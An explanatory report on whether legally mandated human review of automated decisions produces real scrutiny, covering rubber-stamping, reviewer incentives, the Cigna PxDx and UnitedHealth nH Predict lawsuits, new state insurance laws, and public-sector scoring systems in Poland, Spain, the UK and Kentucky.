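# Mandatory human review of automated decisions and whether it produces real scrutiny

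## What human-review rules require and how review becomes rubber-stamping

A human-review mandate requires a person to review an automated decision or output, either before it takes effect or on request. Legislators, regulators and companies apply such rules to welfare claims, credit, hiring, medical insurance and, more recently, the actions of AI agents. The automated part can also be something simpler than AI, such as a fixed formula that sorts job seekers into categories. The rationale is that automated systems make mistakes, sometimes with grave consequences for the person concerned, and that a human reviewer can catch them.

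Critics doubt that human reviewers really scrutinize automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for the harm an algorithm does. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before a democratic review approves its use. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make the narrower complaint that developers and officials use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without saying what the human does. These criticisms apply more to some rules than others, because rules differ greatly in what they require of the reviewer.

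### Who reviews what

Some mandates require a person to approve each decision the system drafts before it goes out. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate and contrast it with a switch, where the system acts by default and a person can step in to stop it or change the result. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose a system gives a clerk thirty seconds to veto a payment before releasing it. The clerk is supervising a running system, even though the step looks like approval, because the payment goes out unless the clerk acts.

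An operator can supervise a system live by watching a dashboard, or an auditor can check it afterwards by reading the week's logs. The auditor can change how the system treats future applicants but usually comes too late to help those already assessed. Checking only a sample of outputs has a similar weakness, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). People outside the sample get no review, and an error may be found only after it has caused harm.

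Review on request starts when the affected person objects, so it takes little work if few people do. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it, so a small number of objections does not show that the decisions were sound. Few people will also appeal a mistake in their own favour.

An organisation can combine these arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight. In its hospital examples, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

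### Formal and substantive review

Formal review meets the rule on paper because a named person approved the output. In substantive review, the person examines the case and could reach, and act on, a different conclusion. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, which is enough to satisfy a requirement for formal review.

A reviewer can scrutinize some decisions and rubber-stamp others in the same sitting. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, although red-rated candidates have the most to lose from a wrong score. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* treats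 those red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

The EDPS defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight separately. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person with the power and position to monitor the system in substance is actively involved and improves the quality of decisions, rather than performing a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It is "effective" when it tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm and making decisions fairer and more reliable. The definitions overlap, since better decisions are an outcome, but the distinction is useful if "meaningful" describes how the reviewer works and "effective" describes the result. For example, a doctor with full authority to disagree can study a file for ten minutes and still miss the error. Something similar happened in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 participants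 supervised AI agents writing software. Many ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

### Five things a rule can fix

No law can order a person to think. A rule can fix one or more of the following.

1. That a person is present. The rule demands a human decision-maker or restricts decisions by machine alone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes this form when it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and how much the person must then do has become a legal question of its own.
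2. That the person has authority to change the result. The EU's AI Act, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
3. Which tasks the person must do, such as opening the file or writing down reasons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before the machine's recommendation appears.
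4. How much time the person has. A rule can set minutes per case directly, or set them indirectly with a workload cap, a limit on how many cases one person may review in a given time. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for technical specialists and compliance staff, asks for "a manageable caseload" and gives no number. American rules for people who read cervical smears do give one.
5. Signs of attention. Some cars watch the driver's eyes. Airport security uses software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener reacts.

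Rules about tasks, time and attention set a minimum amount of reviewing work, or an effort floor. They give an inspector more to check than a rule that only requires a human decision-maker, but meeting them doesn't rule out rubber-stamping. A reviewer may lack the power to change the decision, lack the time to examine it, or have enough time but spend it on something else. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq distinguishes between the stated control (the policy), the operating control (the mechanism that makes the policy work) and the evidence that it operated. According to the analysis, an approval record may show that someone approved a decision without showing what that person had in front of them.

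Review times are better evidence that scrutiny didn't happen than that it did. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, which is too short to read a medical file. A log showing five minutes per case would have proved much less, because the doctor could have spent that time reading the file or answering email.

### Why rules rely on proxies

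Rule-makers want reviewers to put in effort, but effort is hard to observe, so the natural alternative is to judge reviewers by their results. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why judging by results gets harder as the automated system improves.

In their model, the system is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q(e)*, so the final output is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*). If the error rate is 3% and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, final accuracy is 98.8%, compared with 97% if the reviewer does nothing. Because the difference is 1.8 percentage points, an employer who checks a few dozen outputs will struggle to tell the two reviewers apart.

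If the employer pays an amount *R* for each correct output, a little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *q′(e)*, where *p* is the system's error rate and *q′(e)* is the resulting gain in the catch rate. The reviewer stops adding effort once the extra pay no longer covers the cost of that effort, *c′(e)*, so the employer must pay *R* = *c′(e)* / (*p* × *q′(e)*) to sustain a given level of effort. If the system's error rate falls to a tenth, the necessary payment rises tenfold. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, although the minimum they derive for the general case rises more slowly than the payment here.

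Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school had earlier described a simpler version of the problem. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might delay adopting a better system, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among real cases and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how large the bonus is, not on the system's own error rate. In practice, the planted errors must resemble natural ones, since reviewers who can tell them apart may save their effort for the planted ones. The model also assumes that reviewers weigh only effort against pay. Doctors and caseworkers have professional duties and consciences,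 so the result describes the pressure on them better than it predicts what they will do. But inspectors cannot see conscience either, so rules rely on signatures, log entries, minutes and cases per day.

### Three causes of rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output because a machine produced it, or to overlook what the system missed. The AI Act mentions it by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They report that psychologists understand it mainly as misplaced attention and suspect that tiredness, training, screen design and workload are among the causes. Expertise does not remove it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which wrong AI suggestions made 27 radiologists significantly less accurate, whatever their experience. Automation bias is also hard to prove afterwards, because one bad approval could be an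 ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to need expert witnesses who examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps.

Even a reviewer with no special trust in machines may have too many cases to check properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, which is likely when AI output is easy to produce and reviewing capacity grows slowly. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), an experienced reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the risk of an error, and looks closely only if the risk passes a threshold. Time spent on one draft delays the others, so the threshold rises as the queue grows, and a draft that would be read closely on a quiet day gets less checking on a busy one. Some quick approvals are sensible rather than rubber stamps, because a reviewer who skims routine cases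 to study doubtful ones may catch more errors than one who gives every case equal time.

Reviewers may also approve a decision they can see is wrong because they have no real power to disagree. When Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers, advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against welfare recipients' declared income, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. But performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

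Reviewers may rubber-stamp decisions because of heavy workloads, lack of authority or automation bias, and a remedy for one cause may not address the others. A workload cap doesn't help a Polish adviser whose manager forbids overrides, and a guarantee of authority does little for someone who never suspects the system is wrong. Heavy workload is also a suspected cause of automation bias. A log full of approvals looks the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to identify the cause.

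### What an override rate can show, and what a floor costs

The first statistic used is usually the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. This rate can be the same for careful and random review. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 300 (3%) are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and makes no false corrections overrides 180 outputs, a rate of 1.8%. Another reviewer, who reads nothing and overrides 180 outputs at random, has the same rate.

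| | Careful reviewer | Random overrider |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 180 | 180 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors corrected | 180 | about 5 |
| Errors left in place | 120 | about 295 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | about 175 |

The override rate alone cannot distinguish real scrutiny from rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing it with the system's measured error rate, which helps a little. Someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing. If a system made 300 errors and the reviewer overrode 180 cases, the reviewer caught at most 180 of the errors and may have caught fewer. A high override rate is also ambiguous because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, efforts to counter automation bias can push people into rejecting sound outputs.

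The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct, is more informative. Measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the employer can know this for errors it plants itself. If it planted 100 errors that were as hard to spot as the real ones, the careful reviewer would find about 60 and the random overrider about two.

The same invented figures show how many hours a minimum review time adds for each extra error found. At two minutes a case, the careful reviewer spends about 333 hours on the 10,000 outputs and finds 180 errors, a little under two hours for each. If a new rule requires five minutes, the reviewer spends another 500 hours. If the catch rate then rises to 70%, those hours turn up 30 more errors, at about 17 hours each. That is time well spent to catch a wrongful refusal of cancer treatment, but absurdly long for a misfiled support ticket.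 If a better system cut the error rate to 0.3%, the same 500 hours would turn up only three more errors, at about 167 hours each. All of this assumes that the reviewer spends the added minutes reading, since just leaving the file open longer would catch no more errors.

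## Health insurers whose doctors must approve denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. This doctor, a "medical director" employed by the insurer, is supposed to read the patient's records and the coverage policy before deciding. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported that medical directors at Cigna had been signing refusals in bulk without opening the files. Cigna, which then covered or administered plans for 18 million people, disputes this account, and patients are suing over the practice.

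### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica reconstructed how it works from internal documents and interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and, for each one, the diagnoses that it accepted as a reason for paying.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor sent Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
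3. Software compared the two codes with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically, and each patient received a letter over that doctor's name calling the treatment "not medically necessary".

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. The company's records show a slower average of 1.2 seconds per claim, across more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. At that pace, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. An average of 1.2 seconds leaves time for very few careful reviews. If Cigna's doctors had spent the entire 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have finished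 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials per doctor provides a separate check. In January and February 2022, one medical director denied 121,000 claims, a second denied more than 80,000, and a third denied more than 63,000. If the first had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each claim would have received about ten seconds. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the figures were denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

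The older review process had protected some patients because it was expensive. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director looked at it. Paying for a cheap test made more sense than denying it. PxDx removed most of the cost of a denial. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it had previously paid for without review. Its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or some $135 per denied claim. Cigna added the test, although its staff also expected "a negative customer experience".

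Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, defended it to ProPublica as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for unneeded or harmful care. If the list is medically sound, most of the denials may have been correct however quickly a doctor signed them. ProPublica's figures cover the speed and number of denials, but not how many were wrong.

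An independent reviewer found that at least one of these denials was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient could hardly document one without a test. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so opening the file would not have been enough to correct this denial. Few patients get that far; Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

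### Cigna's account

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It also said that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care. The process covers about 50 relatively low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. Cigna said that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in its network should not bill them for the refused amount.

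Cigna says on its fact page about the process that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. For vitamin D tests, more than 200 diagnosis codes lead to automatic payment. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

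These points help show how much harm a wrong denial does, and several are substantial, but they are little help in judging the doctor's review. No medical director sees the 94% of claims that the software pays, so that figure can't show whether anyone examined the rest. The relevant number is the share of flagged claims that medical directors decided to pay, which Cigna's public statements don't include.

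Cigna describes the review in more detail in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions. Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the applicable coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. It argues that they could work efficiently because the policies already incorporated the medical evidence. It calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but gives no figure of its own.

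In both accounts, medical directors approved denials the software had proposed. The accounts differ on whether the directors considered each claim first. Even in Cigna's account, the directors worked from billing information rather than the patient's medical record, where the outside reviewer found the reason to pay for van Terheyden's test.

Cigna (2025) also denied, in its answer to the patients' complaint, that PxDx is an "algorithm". Computer scientists use the word for any fixed sequence of steps, which would include comparing codes with a list. Cigna's claim that PxDx involves no machine learning is more defensible. The label matters little for the quality of review, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a neural network, but whether a law written for AI applies could depend on it.

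### What the court decided in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Six patients sued Cigna in California. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna used PxDx to deny their claims "without any real doctor involvement", although it had promised in its policies that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge generally assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

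Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* on 31 March 2025. Two of the three claims rested on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under ERISA | Fell for all six patients | They had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
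| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Went on for three | They adequately alleged that Cigna broke its promise of a decision by a medical director |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Went on for two | They adequately alleged a breach of the state's rule that a licensed clinician must decide; a third patient had sued too late |

Drozd made one finding based on evidence, which was that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer had stated in an affidavit that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter and that these three had received none. The patients offered nothing to contradict this.

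The central dispute was over what it means for a medical director to make a decision. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Drozd rejected this even under the standard most favourable to Cigna, which lets a plan administrator interpret the plan unless its reading conflicts with the plain language. He held that it was not enough for an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In effect, he read the promise of a human decision as requiring more than formal review, though he did not say how much more.

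Drozd applied the same reasoning to California's Health and Safety Code, which lets only a licensed physician or a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" refuse care as medically unnecessary. The code sets no minimum review time, but he relied on the alleged 1.2 seconds, reasoning that a doctor working at that speed could not even oversee the algorithm. A court can therefore treat an extremely short review as evidence that no clinician made the decision, although a review of 30 seconds, for example, would be much weaker evidence.

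Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California claim. Drozd disagreed, because ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance, and he considered the clinician rule such a law. He reasoned that Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets a machine decide medical necessity, and that the rule probably leads insurers to pay more claims.

The patients chose not to amend their complaint. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) states that two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. A parallel case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut. The California court has not yet ruled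 on how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim or whether the PxDx denials were unlawful.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

A case against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, concerns pressure on staff to follow a prediction. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the federal insurance programme for older people, sued in Minnesota in November 2023. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and disregarded what patients' own doctors recommended.

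The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

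On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an average over many patients, an employee could give one patient an extra day only by shortening other patients' stays. Such an employee might see that a patient needed another week and still have a strong reason not to say so. As with the Polish employment advisers, the alleged problem is that employees lacked authority, not time.

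UnitedHealth has said publicly that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A central factual dispute is therefore how closely staff had to follow the prediction.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, appeals overturned about 0.18% of denials. The error rate among the other 99.8% is unknown. It could be far lower than 90%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, because ill and elderly patients may give up on a good case. The successful appeals do suggest that the original review missed errors that a second look could find.

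In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). These two claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members about how it would make coverage decisions, much as the fiduciary claim against Cigna does. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information, including on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors. The same judge later set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*).

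### What newer state laws require of the clinician

California tightened its rule with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. An AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The earlier text specified who had to decide, and SB 1120 sets a minimum level of effort by also specifying what that person must review.

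Arizona passed HB 2175 in 2025, and it took effect in July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Minnesota passed its own act in 2026. A Florida proposal would require a "qualified human professional" to analyse a claim independently of any AI system or algorithm before denying it, check the system's output for accuracy, and record who decided and when.

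Unlike some rules elsewhere in medicine, the California and Arizona laws and the Florida proposal set no numerical workload caps: they include no minimum time per claim and no limit on claims per day. Cigna would still have had trouble complying with them if PxDx worked as ProPublica's sources describe. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once without opening a file has not considered each patient's clinical history, which California requires, or reviewed each denial individually, which Arizona requires. Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would not exempt PxDx from California's SB 1120, because Cigna itself calls PxDx software. Reviewing claims after treatment would not exempt it either, because the act also covers retrospective review.

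The answer is less certain if Cigna's version of events is correct. A medical director who looked at the codes, the policy and the basic claim information could argue that a patient's history is not "applicable" to a chemical peel with the wrong diagnosis code. That argument would be weaker for van Terheyden's blood test, where the outcome depended on the patient's history. In Arizona, Cigna would have to show that its doctors exercised their own judgement rather than accepting the software's result, which would be hard with an electronic signature alone.

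An insurer could redesign the process to meet more of the rule's wording without adding much scrutiny. Suppose the software displayed one claim at a time beside a summary of the patient's record, and the doctor clicked "deny" after ten seconds. The 300,000 denials would take about 833 hours, which three full-time doctors could finish in two months. The log would show that a doctor had opened every record, and a regulator would have to prove that ten seconds was too short for a genuine decision.

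A five-minute minimum would rule out that pace. At an assumed $150 an hour for the doctor's time, it would cost $12.50 per denial. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each nerve test it refused, so denying the claims would have stayed profitable. The rule might make it more likely that someone would notice a mistake, but it would not restore the old situation, in which refusing a cheap test cost more than paying for it.

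None of these measures would directly forbid targets like the one naviHealth allegedly set. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement comes closest, because employees who are disciplined for departing from a prediction have little freedom to judge for themselves. But federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the UnitedHealth case. ERISA likewise shields employers from state law when they pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. A patient in such a plan may have to rely on the plan's own promises, as the plaintiffs in both lawsuits do.

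Enforcement also depends on someone knowing how fast doctors review cases. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, but patients learned the numbers only because ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained the records. If insurers had to keep the records that Florida's proposal describes and regulators inspected them, regulators could easily spot 60,000 denials a month under one doctor's name.

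## Public officials who must sign off on a computer's score

Cigna and UnitedHealth saved money whenever a reviewer agreed to a refusal. Police officers, judges and caseworkers have no profit at stake, and the law often makes a computer's score advisory and leaves the final decision to them, at least on paper. It usually says little about what they must read or how long they must spend. In three of the four systems below, officials could depart from the computer's advice but rarely did so where figures exist. In the fourth, in Kentucky, judges departed from it most of the time.

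| System | Who decides | Basis of the figure | How often officials departed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles for unemployed people, Poland, 2014–2019 | Employment adviser | National statistics | Fewer than 1 case in 100 |
| VioGén risk levels for domestic violence, Spain, since 2007 | Police officer | Officials' estimate and an outside audit | About 5 in 100 |
| IPIC recommendations for immigration enforcement, UK | Home Office caseworker | Official statements and partly redacted user guides | No figure given |
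| Pretrial risk scores, Kentucky, from 2011 | Judge | Study of more than a million criminal cases | At least two-thirds of recommendations to release without money bail |

### Profiles for Polish job seekers

Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. An adviser interviewed each person at a computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software scored each piece of data from 0 to 8 and converted the total into a profile. The questions sounded open, but the answer about the main obstacle to returning to work had to fit one of 22 prepared options, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. About 2% of people were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. People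 in profile III could get little of this help and were not required to look for work.

Advisers could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon.

Confidence in the tool does not easily explain why job centre staff approved nearly every profile. In the government's own evaluation, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. "Useless" doesn't necessarily mean inaccurate, and the centres answered as institutions, so individual advisers may have had a higher opinion of it.

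The managers who discouraged overrides are part of the explanation, and so is the purpose of the reform. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any active programme, and local advisers had wide discretion over who received one. The labour ministry had no direct authority over the local centres, and it introduced profiling partly to regain control over how they distributed places. If advisers had changed profiles freely, the ministry would not have regained that control.

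The figure may also understate advisers' discretion. Advisers conducted the interviews, so an adviser who wanted a particular result could have steered a vague reply towards the prepared answer that would produce it. The statistics would then count the profile as accepted, although the adviser had in effect chosen it.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing mainly that parliament, not the government, should have set out in law what data the tool could use. The tribunal agreed in 2018, and profiling stopped the following year. The ruling did not concern the quality of human review, so the tribunal never had to decide whether an adviser who almost never changes the tool's result is making a decision.

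### Risk levels for Spanish women who report abuse

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire about matters such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. VioGén, the interior ministry's software, turns the answers into a risk level. Women at higher levels get more protection, which may include regular patrols past their homes, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the abuser's movements. Judges can also consider the risk level when a woman asks for a restraining order.

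Officers are trained to overrule the risk level when the evidence warrants it. Officials told The New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas carried out this audit from outside after the ministry failed to take up its offer of a free internal one. According to the audit findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the level in 5% of cases, which would mean they almost never lower it, and they raise it less often when they feel overworked.

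The women are presumably in no less danger when the police are busy, so workload seems to have caused the drop. But the auditors warn that their interview sample does not represent victims and lawyers in general.

VioGén's errors can be fatal. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the system had already assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at "negligible" or "low" risk. Most women in the system are at those levels, so this count alone doesn't show that the score is worthless. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) puts the share facing little risk at about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024. If the share was similar in earlier years, the other 15% of women accounted for 43 of the 98 killings and were more than four times as likely to be killed as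 women at the lower levels. The real difference in danger may be larger, since the police were protecting the women at higher levels more closely.

So the score does seem to carry information, which makes frequent agreement more reasonable than it was in Poland. It also makes an officer's mistakes harder to identify. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported being harmed again, so an attack on a woman rated "low" does not necessarily mean the rating was wrong. An officer can improve on the score by noticing when a woman is in more danger than others with the same rating.

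Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped develop VioGén, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their judgement. They may trust it because they have learned that it is usually right, or because they have got out of the habit of checking. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) supports the second explanation, reporting research in which people whose software gave them direct answers relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* adds that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that, according to critics, some follow the software blindly.

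Spain revised the system in January 2025. VioGén 2 drops the lowest level, "no risk", and requires the police to enter more detail about each woman, according to Spain in English (2025). The extra detail may improve the score, and entering it gives the officer more work before the score appears, but neither change gives the officer a new reason to question the result.

### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

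The UK's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration case a caseworker should take up next and what action to consider. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained parts of the user guides after a year of requests, and in *Automating the hostile environment* it objects that the tool treats the two choices differently. Caseworkers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, so accepting is less work for someone with a backlog. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance.

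The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling on whether the department had to release more of the documents. The Home Office said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one does not start the action, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system. It also said that IPIC only puts cases in order and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this account, including the claim that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was deciding whether publication would help people evade immigration controls and did not examine how caseworkers behave.

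In August 2025 Privacy International formally complained to the same regulator under data protection law, asking it to stop the Home Office using IPIC and a second tool, which helps decide how long migrants on bail must wear GPS tags. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* says that reviewers can only accept or reject the tagging tool's recommendation, and that an automatically generated harm score sets how long a person stays under GPS monitoring. If that is right, a reviewer who thinks the period should be somewhat shorter cannot record that in the tool.

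Neither side gives a rejection rate for IPIC, so the effect of requiring a written reason for rejecting a recommendation is unknown. The requirement is useful because the reasons show the designers where the rules go wrong. The Home Office could keep that benefit and weaken the incentive to accept recommendations by also asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. This would take some staff time, but it would provide the missing evidence on whether people who accept recommendations can explain them.

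A caseworker could plausibly catch some of these mistakes. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which immigration records carried the wrong name, photograph or status. A caseworker who looks at the file needs no skill at prediction to notice that the photograph shows somebody else.

### Kentucky's judges, who often disagreed

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For people the tool rated low or moderate risk, the default became release without money bail. A judge could still demand money but had to give a reason. As written, the rule resembles IPIC, where agreeing is also easier.

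In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail. Only 29% were, so judges must have rejected at least two-thirds of the recommendations to release. The law did change how judges set bail at first, but it only slightly raised the share of defendants released before trial, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose, so the judges' caution was not clearly a mistake.

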